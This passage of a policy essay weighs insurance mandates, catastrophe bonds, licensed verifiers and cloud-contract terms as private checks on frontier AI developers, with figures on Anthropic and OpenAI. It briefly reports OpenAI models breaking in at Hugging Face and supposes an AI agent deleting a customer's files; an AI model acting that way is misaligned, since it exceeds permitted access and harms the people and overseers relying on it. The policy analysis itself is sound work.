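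A much earlier delay may have cost Anthropic more. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the technology was. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, about four months before Claude came out, and quickly became the best known among consumers. By May 2026 Anthropic earned about 85 percent of its revenue from businesses, while OpenAI still relied mostly on consumers. We can't know whether an earlier Claude would have done as well as ChatGPT.

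### Does safety win customers?

Some people in the industry think a careful developer can gain more business than it loses. Rolfes says Anthropic must maintain trust and accuracy, among other things, to keep its customers, and thinks a model that goes wrong could damage companies' trust and slow their adoption. Anthropic has marketed itself as the safety-focused developer since its founding, and its share of business spending more than tripled in two years.

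Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He says that when recruits tell rival companies they chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice, those companies nearly always become more interested in it. He thinks customers sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, some safety practices have a negative C, and developers will adopt them without any threat.

Customers are most likely to refuse a developer over failures that hurt the customers themselves. A company whose AI agent deletes its files will probably look for a different developer, and others will hear about it. Trout therefore expects insurers to add little where a product harms its buyers, because the market already punishes the seller. Customers have much less reason to refuse a developer when the victims are strangers. A bank, for example, gains nothing directly from choosing a developer that is better at stopping terrorists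 from misusing its model.

Buyers evidently did not leave OpenAI in large numbers over its models' break-in at Hugging Face, which became public in July 2026. If customers punished developers for such accidents, Anthropic should have benefited, but Mowshowitz describes it as struggling relative to OpenAI and others in the third quarter. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one quarter and OpenAI also had a strong new model.

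Another possible, simpler explanation for Anthropic's rise is that programmers preferred Claude because it wrote better code. In the Menlo Ventures survey, Anthropic had 54 percent of spending on AI for coding.

### Rivals and open-weight models

Because there are several good developers, a customer loses little by refusing one of them. It also means that a developer refused by a careful customer can sell to a less careful one, and a careful developer can lose work to a rival with fewer limits, as Anthropic did at the Pentagon.

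Refusing to deal with a developer is even less effective if it publishes its models' weights, because anyone with suitable computers can then run them. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. A cloud company can refuse to host such a model, but users can run it on another cloud or on their own machines, and nobody can recall the copies. Strict companies can likewise avoid tankers that carry sanctioned oil without ending that trade.

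Exclusion makes the public safer only if users move to something less dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that a careless developer's models cause $100 million of expected harm a year, and every major supplier refuses to serve it. If all its users move to a rival whose models are half as risky, the refusal avoids $50 million of harm. If a quarter of them instead choose open-weight models that are twice as risky as the developer's, perhaps because users can remove the safeguards, it avoids only $12.5 million. The real effect could be better, because Chinese models are usually some months behind, so for now someone with bad intentions would often be switching to a less capable model.

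Suppliers have more leverage over the next open-weight model than over those already published, because its developer still needs chips to train it. The US government restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, so it largely decides whether Nvidia may supply a Chinese developer.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

The American government has forced a developer to withdraw frontier models, which no customer, supplier or investor is known to have done. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1.

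The order avoided the weaknesses of commercial refusal. Anthropic couldn't switch to a more lenient regulator or use its cash to get around a legal restriction. The Commerce Department gave up no revenue by acting, and it didn't need Amazon or Google to agree. A cloud company seeking the same result would have had to persuade its competitors to refuse Anthropic too.

This power also influences developers without a formal order. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, notes that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A June 2026 executive order had described the government's early access to new models as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But developers have good reason to agree to a requested delay if they know the government can force a withdrawal.

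## What would have to change for private enforcement to work on frontier AI?

A rich AI developer can currently operate with little insurance, decide which inspectors to admit and replace most customers who leave. Reformers have proposed several ways to change this, but none would meet all four conditions on its own. The ratings below are rough and assume each proposal takes effect as its supporters describe.

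| Proposal | Leverage | Observability | Loss share | Credible threat to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory catastrophe insurance | High, if a developer can't operate without it | Medium. The insurer can demand access. | Medium. The insurer pays up to the policy's limit. | Uncertain |
| Layered insurance with an industry pool | High only if the first layer is compulsory | Low | High between rivals | Low |
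| Catastrophe bonds | Low, unless the law requires them | Medium, through a safety index | Low | Low |
| Licensed verifiers | High where the law requires a verifier | High | None | Medium, through the government |
| Safety terms in cloud and chip contracts | High if the main suppliers all adopt them | Low without an outside inspector | Medium | Low |

### Compulsory catastrophe insurance

Trout would require only the few developers at the very frontier to buy insurance, and only for named catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover, which would include losses that insurers normally exclude, such as failures of critical infrastructure. A developer could not use an insurer it owns, and the insurer would need a high financial strength rating. Trout's employer, AIUC, would probably gain from a larger AI insurance market, but he finished the research before joining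 and AIUC did not fund it.

A looser rule might achieve very little. If lawmakers required many developers and users to carry $100 million of general AI cover, Trout expects that insurers would compete for the business, exclude catastrophes and learn about the other risks only as claims came in. The largest companies would insure themselves.

Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes, so the plan also depends on liability law. In his 2024 paper, Trout argued that a developer should be liable for a catastrophe even if it wasn't careless. Under his proposal, victims could claim only from the developer, so insurers wouldn't have to cover the same accident under several companies' policies. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* also recommends liability without proof of carelessness for some AI harms. If victims had to prove carelessness, a monopoly insurer could save money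 by keeping the industry's safety customs lax, because courts judge care partly by those customs.

Trout would cap this liability well above what the developer could pay by itself, but doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make anyone more careful. Anthropic had $131 billion before its share offering raised another $81 billion, so it now has roughly $200 billion. It would therefore be hard to set a cap that is well above what Anthropic could pay but not far above $200 billion.

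After talking to insurers, Trout expects a few of them to sell up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for 6 to 10 percent of the limit a year. He thinks the market would probably fail much above $500 million. Developers would then need to form a mutual, as nuclear operators did. If they refused, the government could set up a joint underwriting association, a pool that insurers would have to join. This pool would charge more than a mutual, so the threat of it might persuade developers to cooperate.

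At those prices, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, less than 0.3 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. No discount on that premium would pay for a six-week delay that costs $1.5 billion. The insurer's leverage would come from a law that required developers to have cover to sell their models. If losing its cover stopped Anthropic from selling its models for three months, it would lose about $17 billion of revenue and still owe most of its computing bills. If the insurer had an even chance of discovering a violation, it would have to refuse cover after only a little over a third of the violations it discovered to deter a developer from skipping even the $3 billion delay in the earlier example.

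A joint underwriting association might not refuse cover often, because it exists to make cover available. Lawmakers would have to let it turn away a developer that failed its safety conditions. A mutual might be too willing to refuse, since its members compete and would gain customers if one had to stop selling. The McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts insurers from much of American competition law, but not for boycotts, and Trout notes that a mutual couldn't arbitrarily exclude an AI company. An independent appeals panel, like the one that settles disputes between P&I clubs, would help a mutual show that a refusal was fair.

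Trout also suggests that developers lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear utilities do. This would be awkward for AI companies, because an Anthropic engineer inspecting OpenAI could learn training methods worth far more than the premium. The mutual could afford to hire permanent inspectors instead. If the inspectors cut the yearly chance of a full $2 billion claim by one percentage point, the mutual would save an average of $20 million a year, enough to fund more than 70 inspections the size of METR's at Anthropic.

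The plan's main weakness is that $2 billion is only 0.02% of a $10 trillion catastrophe. Part of Trout's answer is that the insurer would be useful even where it could not pay the full loss, because its only job would be to model and prevent these catastrophes.

No developer mutual existed in July 2026, when AIUC and its partners published *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). The paper lists such a mutual among several institutions that extreme AI risks might require. Afroze has separately proposed mutual pools for AI agents, modelled on the P&I clubs.

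### Sharing losses with rivals and the government

*Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes three layers of coverage for losses too large for one insurer. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure the largest losses.

CSIS proposes that the industry pool pay for catastrophes, as nuclear operators do under the Price-Anderson Act. It cites a sketch by AIUC and its partners in which private insurers would cover about the first $500 million, an industry pool in the low tens of billions would pay next, and the federal government would cover losses beyond that. Developers would have more reason to watch one another under this version than under a pool that covers only routine losses, because they would share the cost of a rival's catastrophe.

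Suppose five developers owe equal shares of a $20 billion pool, and one of them causes a $30 billion accident.

| Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|
| Private insurer | $0.5 billion |
| Developer at fault | $4 billion |
| Other four developers | $16 billion |
| Federal government | $9.5 billion |

Each of the other four developers would pay 13 percent of the $30 billion loss, whereas a nuclear utility with one reactor pays about 1 percent of a comparable bill. But a developer as rich as Anthropic could pay the whole $30 billion itself. If the scheme replaced its ordinary liability, it would owe only $4 billion for an accident it caused. Lawmakers could avoid this by making the developer at fault pay a much larger share before the pool contributed.

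A liability pool for AI developers would not automatically give anyone the right to inspect a developer or shut it out. The nuclear industry needed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, as well as the Price-Anderson Act, which pools liability for accidents. An AI pool would need a body like INPO.

Abraham and another law professor, Catherine Sharkey, argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI are exaggerated and that a private market will develop. CSIS replies that if they are right, the federal layer would never pay out and so would cost nothing. This reply overlooks the moral hazard that a promise of government money creates even before any accident.

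CSIS proposes delaying the federal layer until there is enough data to design it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would first run a database of AI incidents. Companies could report ordinary failures anonymously and with some legal protection, as American pilots can with near misses. A new law would require them to report severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure.

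Congress would also need to define in advance which model failures qualify, how large the losses must be and which official decides. After a 2017 cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over about $1.4 billion because the insurers said an exclusion for acts of war applied. They did not settle until January 2024. As of late 2026, Congress had created neither an industry pool nor a federal backstop for AI.

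### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass hurricane losses to investors, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI developers. A developer would set up a separate company to hold investors' money in safe assets, and would pay the investors a yearly return. If a defined AI catastrophe happened, the company would use some or all of the money to pay for the damage. Otherwise the investors would eventually get it back. Each developer's payments would rise or fall based on an independent safety index.

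The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2 percent of the investors' money a year. It adds four to six times that amount to reward them for taking on a poorly understood risk, so a developer would pay 10 to 14 percent of its cover each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. With so little cover, the index would hardly affect their decisions, because a bad score that added four percentage points to the price of $100 million of cover would cost a developer only $4 million more a year.

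The bonds would also need a rule for deciding when a catastrophe has happened. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as a model gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would be faster, but the event is hard to define well. The bonds could instead pay when AI losses across the industry passed a threshold, but each developer would then have less reason to prevent its own accidents.

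AI Frontiers suggests that if the bonds didn't sell at plausible prices, the risk of catastrophe might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But prices would be an imprecise guide to that risk. A yearly payment of 12 percent could reflect an expected loss of 2 percent, if investors want five times that as extra return, or 4 percent, if they want only twice that. Investors might also demand more because an AI catastrophe would probably hit their technology shares at the same time. They could hedge by betting against those shares, but that costs money too. A sale might also fail only because investors distrusted the bonds' definition of a catastrophe.

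The bond's price couldn't show how bad a catastrophe might be, because investors who put in $500 million lose the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $10 trillion. The price would be more useful for comparing developers. If two bonds had identical terms but one traded at a lower price, it would probably be because investors considered its developer more dangerous. The payments would be less informative, since the index would partly determine them.

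AI catastrophe bonds were still a proposal in July 2026. Investors could read the index before buying them, but they wouldn't have an insurer's power to demand repairs or cancel cover. Developers could also ignore the market unless regulators made the bonds a condition of a licence.

### Licensed verifiers

Other reformers would focus on inspection. In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets safety goals and licenses private regulators to pursue them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. Dean Ball proposed a related system in 2025 and compared it to bank supervision. Fathom, a nonprofit, turned his idea into model legislation.

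The most detailed version is the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan put forward in July. It would apply mainly to developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire a licensed verifier and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including those for models used only inside the company. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another week to judge whether the fixes were adequate.

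This would be much better access than outsiders have now. The bill would also add a threat of exclusion, although the government would carry it out. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could suspend the model for up to 45 days in most cases, then issue renewable 90-day orders.

But the verifier would generally bear none of the losses, because the bill would protect it from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models it had assessed, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. One lawsuit could ruin a small organisation, so few might want the job without some protection. Under the bill, though, a careless verifier would mainly have to fear losing its licence.

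#### Who chooses the referee?

A developer could still choose and pay its verifier. Weil (2026) considers this the central flaw in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, and compares verifiers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for business from the companies whose securities they rated. A developer could likewise look for a lenient verifier. Weil thinks the temptation to do so is worse if a certificate also protects the developer from lawsuits, as California's SB 813 would have allowed, because the developer then has reason to do only what the certificate requires.

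Governments could take away the licences of lenient verifiers, but Weil replies that this requires experts who can second-guess technical judgments. A government with those experts would have much less need for private verifiers.

CSIS, whose paper Fathom funded, answers that nobody supervised the rating agencies, while verifiers would need a public licence. Bills in Connecticut and Ohio bar a verifier's staff from working for the companies they check or owning shares in them. Fathom also argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods, and that the government can remove those that prove unreliable. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks the main advantage is flexibility, because Congress wouldn't have to write technical standards that soon go out of date.

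The Gujarat experiment gives reason to doubt that licensing is enough, because the regulator there could already disqualify dishonest auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could order another assessment to check a verifier's findings, which is similar to the experiment's repeat measurements. But the Act doesn't require verifiers to be assigned at random or paid centrally.

A verifier would also have very few potential clients. If six developers qualified and three verifiers divided them equally, a verifier would have two clients and lose half its income if one left. Congress could keep the verifiers and meet much of Weil's objection by having the government assign them to developers and pay them from a levy on developers. The government would need fewer experts to repeat a sample of the verifiers' work than to inspect every developer directly.

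Weil would instead make developers buy liability insurance and let the insurer do the verifying, perhaps with help from a specialist firm. An insurer that approved a dangerous developer would have to pay claims. Policies would last a year, and the insurer would reassess the developer after a major change such as a new frontier training run. Weil accepts that in an extreme catastrophe the insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor, because neither could pay the full loss. He would therefore keep public oversight of the most extreme risks, and make insurers disclose their risk assessments and face liability for false ones.

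Verification and insurance can work together. CSIS points out that an insurer relying on a verifier's report would still have its own money at risk. Weil says Congress could add an insurance requirement by amending the FRONTIER Act.

#### What has become law?

LegiScan lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

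Connecticut passed a law in 2026 that lets officials license up to five verifiers for a voluntary pilot starting in July 2027. A company could use a verifier's approval as evidence in court, but would not gain immunity. Ohio's bill, which offers stronger legal protection, was still in committee in early August. Virginia has ordered a study, and California's SB 813 failed. Illinois and New York require frontier developers to get outside audits, but do not license the auditors. BillTrack50 reports that the FRONTIER Act would preempt new state requirements on auditing and risk disclosure, so it could override state rules like these.

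### Safety terms in cloud and chip contracts

Cloud companies could act without a new insurance law by putting safety conditions in their contracts. For example, a developer might have to show its cloud supplier a recent verifier's report and repair serious faults by a deadline. If the developer didn't comply, the supplier could withhold computing power for the developer's next training run but keep serving the developer's existing customers. The supplier would lose less revenue than if it ended the whole contract, and hospitals or banks that used the developer's models wouldn't suddenly lose access.

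This would make the suppliers' existing leverage work more like tanker vetting. A supplier could rely on the report instead of inspecting the developer itself, and because the findings came from an outsider, the developer would find it harder to claim that a competing cloud company had invented a safety problem. But the supplier would still lose revenue by refusing to serve the developer, and the developer could train its model on another company's chips.

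Chip companies could require cloud companies to impose the same safety terms, much as Visa holds acquirers responsible for merchants, though this would risk sales to their biggest customers. Such terms are still only an idea. The public details of Anthropic's computing contracts mostly concern price, duration and notice.

Joint action by cloud companies would be more effective but legally riskier. In 1961 the US Supreme Court allowed an antitrust suit by Radiant Burners, a gas burner maker, to go ahead. The company alleged that an industry association had unfairly refused its burners a seal of approval, and that gas companies had agreed not to supply gas for burners without the seal. Cloud companies that agreed to refuse an AI developer could face a similar claim, especially because several of them sell competing models. The McCarran-Ferguson Act wouldn't protect them, because its antitrust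 exemption covers insurance.

The legally safest course is probably for each supplier to read the same report and decide alone, as oil companies do with tankers. If suppliers wanted to agree on a common rule, they could ask the Department of Justice in advance whether it would object, but its answer wouldn't stop a developer from suing. Congress could protect them better with a law that let them jointly refuse to deal with a developer, but only if an independent verifier had found a specified fault and the developer could appeal quickly.

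### Can anyone price the risk?

Insurers have little history to work from, and whether they can insure frontier AI is hotly debated, according to AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers will be able to tell a careful developer from a careless one. In Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re says that if developers keep their most capable models from independent evaluators, insurers will have to charge for uncertainty instead of the actual risk.

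Weil replies that an insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to sell cover. Insurers covered satellites before they had records of satellite losses. If insurers charged more for models they couldn't evaluate, developers could save money by sharing more information.

Suppose an insurer thinks the yearly chance of a $2 billion claim is between 0.1 and 5 percent. The expected annual cost is between $2 million and $100 million. An annual premium of $160 million would probably make the insurer money over time even if the true chance were 5 percent. But if every developer paid the same premium, none would save on it by taking more care. Insurers can therefore sell this cover before they understand the risk well, but they can't yet use the price to reward safety.

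Insurers could still require particular precautions, as cyber insurers do. Trout adds that a premium based only on a company's size and how widely it deploys its models would discourage some risky activity, though it wouldn't make that activity safer. He also thinks insurers handle risks they have considered much better than those they have overlooked. For example, life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with Covid-19, while business-interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily. Trout would therefore require AI insurers to search regularly for new threats.

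The insurance industry's own forecast is that insurers could offer AI policies with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates, according to the abstract of *Underwriting the Agent Economy* on the website of MATS, a research training programme. That forecast concerns AI agents, and the abstract treats catastrophes from frontier models as a separate problem that needs special institutions. Trout and Weil are among the paper's authors. Some people in the industry consider AIUC's warnings overblown and part of a push to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*.

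### Developers in other countries

An American insurance rule wouldn't automatically bind a Chinese developer, but lawmakers could apply it to any company that sells frontier models in the United States, much as ports demand insurance certificates from foreign ships. Trout's rule on insurers' ratings would also keep out obscure insurers like those that cover some sanctioned tankers.

The rule would be much harder to enforce against a developer that publishes its weights and sells nothing, because users can run the model themselves.

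American developers probably wouldn't move abroad to avoid a $200 million premium, because access to American customers is worth far more. They would have more reason to resist a rule that delayed every new model by several months while foreign rivals faced no such delay. Governments could reduce that problem by agreeing on similar rules, but a developer in a country that didn't join would still gain an advantage.

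### Lobbying and public regulation

Insurers that had to cover AI catastrophes might lobby to limit what victims could claim. Trout points out, however, that lawyers for injured people also lobby, that courts sometimes award more when a defendant is insured, and that a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found that insurers had surprisingly little influence. But AI developers would own the mutual insurer he prefers, and they have far more money than most insurers. A mutual might therefore be good at preventing accidents and still oppose stricter liability for its members.

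Governments might also stop building their own expertise if private firms did the inspecting. Trout accepts this concern but argues that private enforcement can support public rules. Car insurers, for example, promoted airbags and then lobbied the government to require them. At Peach Bottom, though, INPO found the problems early and only the NRC could shut the plant. A government that relied entirely on private inspectors might not know enough to make that kind of decision.

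The FRONTIER Act would reduce this risk by giving officials every assessment, access to the supporting evidence and the power to suspend a model. SB 813 would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits, so a mistake by the private certifier could have left victims without compensation.
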